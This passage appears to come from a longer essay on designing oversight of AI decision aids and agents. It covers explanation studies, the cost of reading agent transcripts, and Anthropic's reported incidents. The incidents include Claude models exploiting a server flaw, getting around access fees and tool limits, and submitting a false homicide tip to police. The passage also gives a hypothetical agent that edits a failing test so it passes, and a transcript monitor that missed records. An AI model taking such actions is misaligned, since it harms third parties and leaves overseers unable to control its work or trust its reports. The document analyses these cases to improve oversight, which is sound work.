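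Counts of how often people open explanations are hard to interpret. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) tested a tool for assessing whether an algorithm is fair, and found no correlation between how much people used its pop-up explanations and how well they understood the tool. Clicks did not distinguish curious people from confused ones. Some participants hurried through the tutorial, and several of them overestimated their understanding. This is a problem for any tool that gives explanations only on request, because the people who most need an explanation may feel little need for one.

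People may not read an explanation even when it is on the screen. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of their explanations. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent missed it. Participants also spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8 percent of cases. The hidden instruction was a hard test of whether people read the explanation, because it came with the easiest case in the set and the AI's suggestion matched what every participant had already chosen.

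That agreement may be the main reason they missed it. Across all the cases, participants spent only about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with their first. This saves time, but it means people look least carefully when they and the AI have made the same mistake. On their own, participants were right 65.5 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent. If their errors were independent, they would agree in about 57 percent of cases, and about one agreement in six would be wrong. If the same cases were difficult for both, more of the agreements would be wrong.

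### What checking costs

Overreliance is accepting an AI's suggestion when it is wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking a suggestion against what they stand to gain, whereas some researchers attribute overreliance to fixed habits of mind. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their explanation in five experiments, most of which used mazes, with 731 participants in total.

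Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one, normally with 80 percent accuracy. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The explanation therefore accurately showed the route behind the answer and contained the evidence that the answer was wrong.

In the first experiment, the highlighted path reduced overreliance when the mazes were 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference when they were 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. People can solve a small maze almost as easily as they can check a path through it, but in a 50 by 50 maze, following a highlighted path is much easier than finding one alone.

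The next experiment replaced the highlighting with written directions such as "left, up, right". These described the same path, but participants had to trace it themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people with the highlighted path, and about as many as people with no explanation. A further version, used on the largest mazes, made errors more obvious by turning the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions. The group was small and this part of the research was exploratory, but the result closely fits the definition of observability. The route and the fault in it were available in every version, but the versions differed in how much work they left to the person.

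To draw the blue line, however, the software must detect that the path has crossed a wall, and software that can do this could reject the path instead. The technique is more useful where a program can detect a problem that it can't solve. For example, a hospital system might detect that a recommended dose conflicts with a patient's kidney results without being able to determine which of the two is wrong.

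In a further experiment, participants earned a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and the larger bonus reduced overreliance. A rough calculation can assume that one suggestion in five is wrong and that checking always leads to the right exit. Checking is then worth an average of 10 cents a maze at the higher bonus and 0.2 cents at the lower. The experiments usually paid $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. At that rate, the higher bonus justifies 30 seconds of checking per maze and the lower one 0.6 seconds. People also care about doing a task well, so they won't follow this arithmetic exactly, but they may have sensible reasons not to open an explanation that takes a minute to find and read.

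### Hiding the answer as well as the explanation

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether changing how people receive an AI's advice would make them think harder about it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly for 75 percent of the meals.

Two designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. Three others used what the researchers call cognitive forcing. The on-demand design required participants to click a button to see the suggestion and explanation. Another had them make their own choice first and then let them revise it. The third made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion and explanation. The table gives the average results for finding the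 right ingredient.

| Measure | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the on-demand button appears to have worked about as well as the alternatives. This result does not show that explanations on request are better than explanations that are always visible, because the button hid the AI's suggestion too. Participants knew that the AI had an answer they hadn't seen, so they didn't need to suspect a mistake before clicking. Until they clicked, they had only the meal and their own judgment to go on. Many decision aids show the answer immediately and hide only the reasons, and the experiment did not test that arrangement.

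Forcing did not improve the overall score because participants did worse with it when the AI was right. The AI's suggestions were correct for three-quarters of the meals. For those meals, the averages imply that participants found the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time with immediate advice and 67 percent with forcing. Losing 5 points on each of three meals nearly cancels a gain of 19 on the fourth. Forcing would be more useful where a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary doubt. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and they performed best on the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted least.

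### Nurses with predictions and annotations

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, of Ohio State University, tested explanations that users did not have to request. They describe the study in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. They did this under four conditions: with no AI, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with annotations that highlighted relevant data, and with both the prediction and the annotations.

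Participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made little difference. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker.

"120 percent worse" means that the change in concern was 120 percent of the difference between participants' ratings of emergencies and other cases without AI. Suppose unaided participants rated their concern at an average of 7 out of 10 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A misleading prediction that shifted concern by 120 percent of this gap would lower the rating for an emergency from 7 to 3.4, below the average for patients who were not in danger.

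The participants had the data they needed to disagree. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), every condition included a display of vital signs and laboratory results, and performance collapsed even when the explanatory data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "roundly overwhelmed" whatever effect the annotations had. The annotations were visible and timely, but participants had to work to combine them with the patient's history, while they could read the prediction from the red bar without that effort.

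Most participants were students, and they rated old cases rather than caring for patients, so the percentages may not apply on a hospital ward. The comparison between conditions is more informative, and other experiments also suggest that an explanation can make advice more convincing without making its errors easier to see. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people followed an AI's predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with no explanation.

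The Ohio State group suggests that a machine should show how its assumptions differ from the facts, even when it can't detect the difference itself. A display can do this by putting the two side by side. In an example from the group's article, an AI labels a patient "low risk" after missing a slow rise in heart rate over several hours. If the label appeared on a graph of the heart rate, with the range typical of low-risk patients shaded in, a nurse could see the heart rate rising above that range.

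### Keeping information in view

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) directly compared constant and on-request displays, but of an AI's sources rather than its explanations. In the study, 372 participants each wrote a short argumentative essay with help from a chatbot. The sources were in a collapsed list that participants could open, on cards that appeared when they pointed at a citation, in a list at the end of each answer, or in a sidebar that stayed in view beside the text.

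As the number of citations rose, sidebar users' automated scores for critical thinking improved relative to those of people with the collapsed list. Based on the published coefficients, sidebar users scored lower with few citations and higher above very roughly 20. Participants saw about 26 on average. People with the collapsed list, however, spent more time reading sources, an average of 69 seconds against 52 for sidebar users. The layout had no significant effect on how much people trusted the chatbot.

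These results don't show that constant display is always better, and they may understate the problem with showing information only on request. Every participant had to cite at least four sources, so they all had a reason to look for them. A user who receives a plausible recommendation in the middle of a shift may have no reason to look.

### What a request can contribute

There are good reasons not to display every explanation. If a decision aid makes 200 recommendations in a shift and each explanation takes 15 seconds to read, reading them all takes 50 minutes. As with added cockpit cues, reading them takes attention away from other tasks. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that matched each claim in an AI's answer about research papers with the evidence for it. The display increased critical scrutiny, but participants rated it significantly less usable than the ordinary version.

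People's questions also differ. A new nurse may want to know what a laboratory value means, while an experienced colleague wants to know whether the prediction included a drug given an hour ago. An explanation long enough to answer both would bore one of them and might confuse the other, so it makes sense to let each ask.

Dialogue can reveal more than a single explanation, because one answer can suggest the next question. Woods cites research by Alty and Coombs on people who sought advice from human specialists. In the unsatisfactory consultations, the adviser kept control, asked for particular facts and gave a solution with little indication of how they had reached it. Spillner and colleagues cite a long line of researchers who argue that AI explanations would be more useful if they were interactive. A nurse might ask whether a patient would still be low risk if the heart rate kept rising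 for two more hours, and then whether the prediction had used the latest reading. No designer could put every such comparison on a fixed display, so a conversation can reveal a problem that neither the designer nor the nurse foresaw. Something still has to prompt the first question, but the answers may be enough to prompt the rest.

Software could also offer an explanation without waiting for a request. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) asked people what behavior shows that a user needs one. The answers included input errors, moving back and forth through the settings, and repeatedly clicking on things that don't respond. A program could detect all of these, but they are signs of users who already know they are stuck, so the Royal Majesty's officers, who thought all was well, would have shown none of them.

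An explanation on request is most useful when other feedback has prompted the question. For example, a staged display of the autopilot's effort would give a crew a reason to ask why the correction was growing while they still had time to use the answer. The display wouldn't have to identify the cause. An explanation that traced the correction to a fuel leak could then save the crew a long search.

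This also suggests that when users question few of an aid's errors, designers should focus on feedback that leads users to question more of them, rather than on better explanations. Suppose users question 10 percent of the errors, and the explanation lets them correct 90 percent of those. They correct 9 percent of all errors, and a perfect explanation would raise this only to 10 percent. If better feedback led users to question 80 percent of the errors, the original explanation would let them correct 72 percent of all errors.

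## Activity records of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human direction between them. A programmer might ask an agent to fix a bug, then return from a meeting to find the work finished. The agent also leaves a record of what it did, which developers call a transcript or trace. Like an explanation available on request, this record helps only someone who reads it, and it can run to hundreds of pages.

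### What the record contains

Most records contain five kinds of material. The instructions include the user's request and any standing rules from the company that runs the agent. The reasoning text is what the model writes between actions. Tool calls are the commands it issues, such as opening a file or loading a web page. Results are what the tools return. File changes show which lines the agent added or deleted.

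Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error on invoices. The agent writes that the tax calculation is the likely cause, opens three files and edits one. It then runs the program's tests, and two fail. It corrects its own code to pass one test, writes that the other is out of date, and edits that test so that it passes. The user would probably want to know that the agent edited the test, because the test may have been right, but in the record this edit looks much like any other.

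When an agent finishes, it normally writes a short report. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which collected Reddit complaints about agents that behaved unexpectedly, points out that users must either rely on this report, which may be inaccurate, or inspect the trace themselves. The reasoning text can also mislead. Tool calls and results are usually more reliable evidence, because the software around the model records them as they happen, but they take the longest to read.

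### How long one record takes to read

This estimate uses invented figures to show the scale of the problem. A coding agent takes 600 steps in four hours. Each step has 60 words of reasoning, a 20-word tool call and a 200-word result. A supervisor reads 240 words a minute and 500 lines of code an hour.

| Part of the record | Amount | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 480 words | 2 minutes |
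| Reasoning text | 36,000 words | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Tool calls | 12,000 words | 50 minutes |
| Results | 120,000 words | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| File changes | 1,500 lines | 3 hours |
| Total | | 14 hours 42 minutes |

Each hour of the agent's work takes nearly four hours to read, so a supervisor who did nothing but read would still fall behind a single agent. If 20 agents did similar tasks in parallel, their records would take 294 hours to read, or more than seven 40-hour weeks.

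If the display cut each step to a ten-word summary, the supervisor could read one agent's steps in 25 minutes and all 20 agents' in a little over eight hours. This is much faster than reading the full text, but the summaries leave out more than 95 percent of the words, and the supervisor can't be sure that they keep the important ones.

### The dispute over hidden file names

In early 2026, users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, argued with its developers about what a summary of the agent's actions should include. Programmers often run Claude Code in a text terminal, where its actions scroll past as it works. It had been listing each file it read, but after an update it showed a line such as "Read 3 files" instead.

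Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied to the complaints on the forum Hacker News. According to Tessl, which makes tools for developers who use agents, Cherny argued that the change reduced cognitive overload and made the interface easier to follow. Users could still see the details by turning on "verbose mode".

Users wanted the file names mainly so that they could interrupt early. One said that seeing which files Claude was reading had often shown when to stop it and supply missing context. Another worked on a code base with several hundred library projects, where an agent could easily start fixing the problem in the wrong one. These developers noticed an unexpected name without searching for a mistake, which is the kind of noticing that Woods and Sarter's critical test requires.

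Verbose mode was a poor substitute because it added a great deal of other output. A developer who uses a screen reader explained that users like them can't glance at a terminal, because the software either speaks a piece of text or leaves it out. This developer had to choose between a line with too little information and too much output. Anthropic then changed verbose mode to show file paths but leave out the full reasoning and some other details.

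Cherny was right that a terminal full of file paths can hide more important lines, and forum complaints don't show how many users preferred the shorter display. But "Read 3 files" omits the file names, which would help a developer notice that the agent had read the wrong files, and keeps the count, which rarely matters. A line such as "Read 3 files in the billing project" would be almost as short and would still show when the agent had gone to the wrong project. If the user had asked for work on the shipping project, the display could also flag that line as a departure from the request.

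### What people miss when they check an agent's work

Nobody seems to have measured whether Claude Code's users caught fewer mistakes after the change. Experiments on other displays suggest that showing more of the record is not enough to help users catch mistakes.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. The existing display was a long list of the agent's steps with summaries in between, and participants using it missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. Such errors are hard to catch because each step can look sensible. In a hypothetical comparison of hotel prices, an agent might read one price without tax and the rest with it, and the mistake would be a single number on one of many pages.

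The researchers tried three alternative designs, then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. This is an improvement by the definition of observability, because the display took less work to interpret. But if the extra confidence leads people to check less next time, they may catch fewer errors.

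In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects, meaning faults that produce no error message. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their defect detection rate varied substantially between tasks, while their confidence stayed about the same.

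Suppose an agent writes a program that calculates shipping costs and silently skips any order without a postcode. A user who tries ten ordinary orders gets ten correct answers. Trying another hundred ordinary orders would raise the user's confidence but not expose the fault, because only an order without a postcode can do that. A display of test coverage showing that no such order had been tested would have given the user a reason to try one.

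*Looks Fine to Me* separates how well people think they are overseeing an agent, what they do to oversee it, and whether their oversight works. A company that measures oversight by counting how often employees open an agent's activity record captures only what they do. Visible failures prompted participants to look more closely, though the effect didn't always last.

People's own reports are also limited, because people can report a failure only if they noticed it. This probably explains why, in *Babysitting AI Agents*, users who thought a failure plausible but said they had never experienced it rated it as less noticeable than users who had. Some of the users who reported no experience of a failure may have had it and missed it, so surveys of this kind probably understate the failures that are hardest to see.

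### The false tip in Philadelphia

These participants at least knew they were supposed to be checking something. When a company runs many agents unattended, perhaps nobody looks at a particular record.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites and servers. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or a fee that restricted access to data, used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool, and submitted sensitive forms. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

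On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted an invented tip through a Philadelphia police form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

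Anthropic and the police both had stored evidence of the false tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the evidence in its test logs on September 28. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's tip records after Anthropic told them about it. It had been marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam filter worked as intended, since the tip was worthless to detectives, but hiding it also removed a chance for someone to ask who was sending false tips.

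*Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7. Anthropic had taken 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". It may have spent the nine days preparing the report and dealing with the other agencies involved, but most of the delay came from detection.

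The search that uncovered the tip seems to have begun for a different reason. In July, Anthropic started reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model attacks a practice system. Some Claude models had broken into real systems during these tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet.

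Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic extended the review to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It looked first for incidents as serious as the break-ins, and looked for milder cases only after finding none. Most of the cases in the October report came from this review. A search for break-ins would have been unlikely to flag a public form that anybody can fill in.

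An alert for this tip would have been hard to write in advance. The form worked as intended, so there was no error message, and the model was inventing its own tasks, so there was no expected behavior to compare with. "Submitted a form" is also as context-sensitive as "valve X is closed". Submitting a form that asks for a favorite color hardly matters, but submitting a homicide tip could waste detectives' time or distress a family.

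A simpler display might still have caught the police tip. Suppose the agent submits 200 forms in a day, and a page groups them by the kind of organization that received them. A supervisor could read the groups in under a minute, and "police: 1" would stand out among shops and newsletters. The designer would have to foresee that sending things to strangers matters, but wouldn't have to think of murder inquiries. Preventing the submission, though, would require the agent to pause before sending the form. The pause matters because a tip stays in police records once it arrives, whereas a programmer can usually undo a file change.

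### Showing changes, departures and next steps

For an AI agent, the kind of feedback Woods and Sarter wanted in cockpits would show when the agent changes its plan or goes beyond its task, and what it is about to do.

Some coding agents already display a to-do list. The list shows the current plan, but if the agent rewrites item 4, a user who returns an hour later can't tell that it changed. The heating controller that displays only "away" has the same defect. The agent could fix this by keeping the old item visible but crossed out, with the time and reason for the change.

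*Babysitting AI Agents* recommends arranging the record by goals and sub-goals rather than by time, and presenting updates as points where the user can intervene. In the invoice example, the edited test would appear under "make the tests pass", where a user could see that the agent had met the goal by changing the test. This proposal hasn't been tested. The nearest evidence comes from the interface that listed requirements and assumptions, which saved time but didn't improve accuracy.

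What an agent does after a refusal seems especially worth showing. Anthropic attributes most of the behavior in its October report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent that keeps trying new routes after a refusal can hide its difficulties, as an autopilot does when it silently compensates for a problem, because the user sees only steady progress. A display could count refusals and show what the agent tried after each one, and its designers wouldn't need to predict which restriction the agent would meet.

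Software can detect departures from scope by comparing each action with the instructions, provided the instructions are explicit. Fortune mentions another case in which a Claude model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submission. A simple rule could have blocked that, but the same kind of rule would not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, because nobody had forbidden submitting forms. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* also found that users' ideas of a correct result are subjective and change as they go along. A user may not know that something is out of scope until the agent does it.

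Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, that monitors an agent while it works. It looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person, which gives people time to deal with the problem. However, it covers only a few kinds of unwanted behavior, and it ends the whole task instead of redirecting it.

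The requirement that agents' interfaces have met least well is showing the next step. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reviewed existing agents and found that users could generally inspect what an agent had done, but that agents very rarely stopped for confirmation. Users could interrupt at any time but had no guidance on when to look.

Stopping before every step is also a poor solution, as another invented example shows. An agent needs 60 steps of one minute each, and each step has a 2 percent chance of going wrong. A check takes the user two minutes and reveals any error. If there is one, the agent redoes everything since the last check.

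| When the user checks | Chance that a stretch of work is free of errors | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 30% | 208 minutes |
| After every 10 steps | 82% | 88 minutes |
| After every step | 98% | 184 minutes |

Each stretch and its check take 12 minutes, and the stretch has a 0.82 chance of being sound, so the middle row is 12 divided by 0.82, multiplied by six stretches. On these figures, checking after every ten steps is easily the fastest option. But the calculation assumes that every check reveals every error, and the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fell well short of that. It also treats all steps alike, although a user would want to see an irreversible step before it happens, wherever it falls in the sequence.

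### Summaries and flags written by another AI

Since people can't read all the records, companies increasingly have a second AI system read them and select what to report. Having a machine select what matters is an old workaround, although a language model can take in far more context than the diagnostic programs of the 1980s could.

The best argument for automated review of agent records is scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review those 9.2 million.

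The search found the four break-ins that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Finding known cases is a sensible but lenient test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16, if each detection were independent. The real chance would probably be higher, because all four came from evaluations built by the same partner and may have looked alike. The result is reassuring about similar break-ins but less informative about unfamiliar kinds of trouble.

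Anthropic's earlier search shows how such a system can fail. The search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic relied on an AI agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, including a record of the fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic found the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator.

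The gap triggered no alert, and a reader of the first results could not have seen it. A monitor that has read everything and found nothing wrong produces the same empty list as one that never received the files. The missing "backup complete" line in a log poses the same problem, and the remedy is similar. A monitoring page could show how many transcripts exist, how many the monitor has read, and which groups it has left out. Its operators could also occasionally insert a few records with known faults and check that the monitor flags them.

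The monitor can also misclassify an action when it has the right record. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions in a day and ten are serious departures. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the departures and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other actions will produce nine correct flags and about 100 false ones, and will miss one departure. A supervisor who has dismissed a dozen false flags in a row may well dismiss the next flag too, even if it is correct.

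A flag is much more useful if it links to the evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a test in which monitors must find consequential choices that the agent did not bring to the user's attention and locate the supporting passage in the record. Such a choice might be an assumption the agent made because the instructions were incomplete, or a deviation from the user's specifications. In the invoice example, a good flag would read "changed a test so that it passes" and open at the edit, so the user could judge it in seconds without relying on the monitor's opinion.

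That protects users against false flags but does little about missed ones. A second AI that reads the first one's summaries won't help much if both came from the same model, since they may overlook the same things, much as the chart and radar map that the officers of the Royal Majesty compared both relied on one receiver. Having people read a small random sample of unflagged records would be a more independent check. If they read 300 and found no departures, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of the unflagged records contained a departure they could recognize. Among a million unflagged records, there could still be nearly 10,000 with such a departure.

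The October report prompted Anthropic to turn off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior. Rijo reports that new tools blocked every case the report described. The company had already found these cases, as with the four break-ins.
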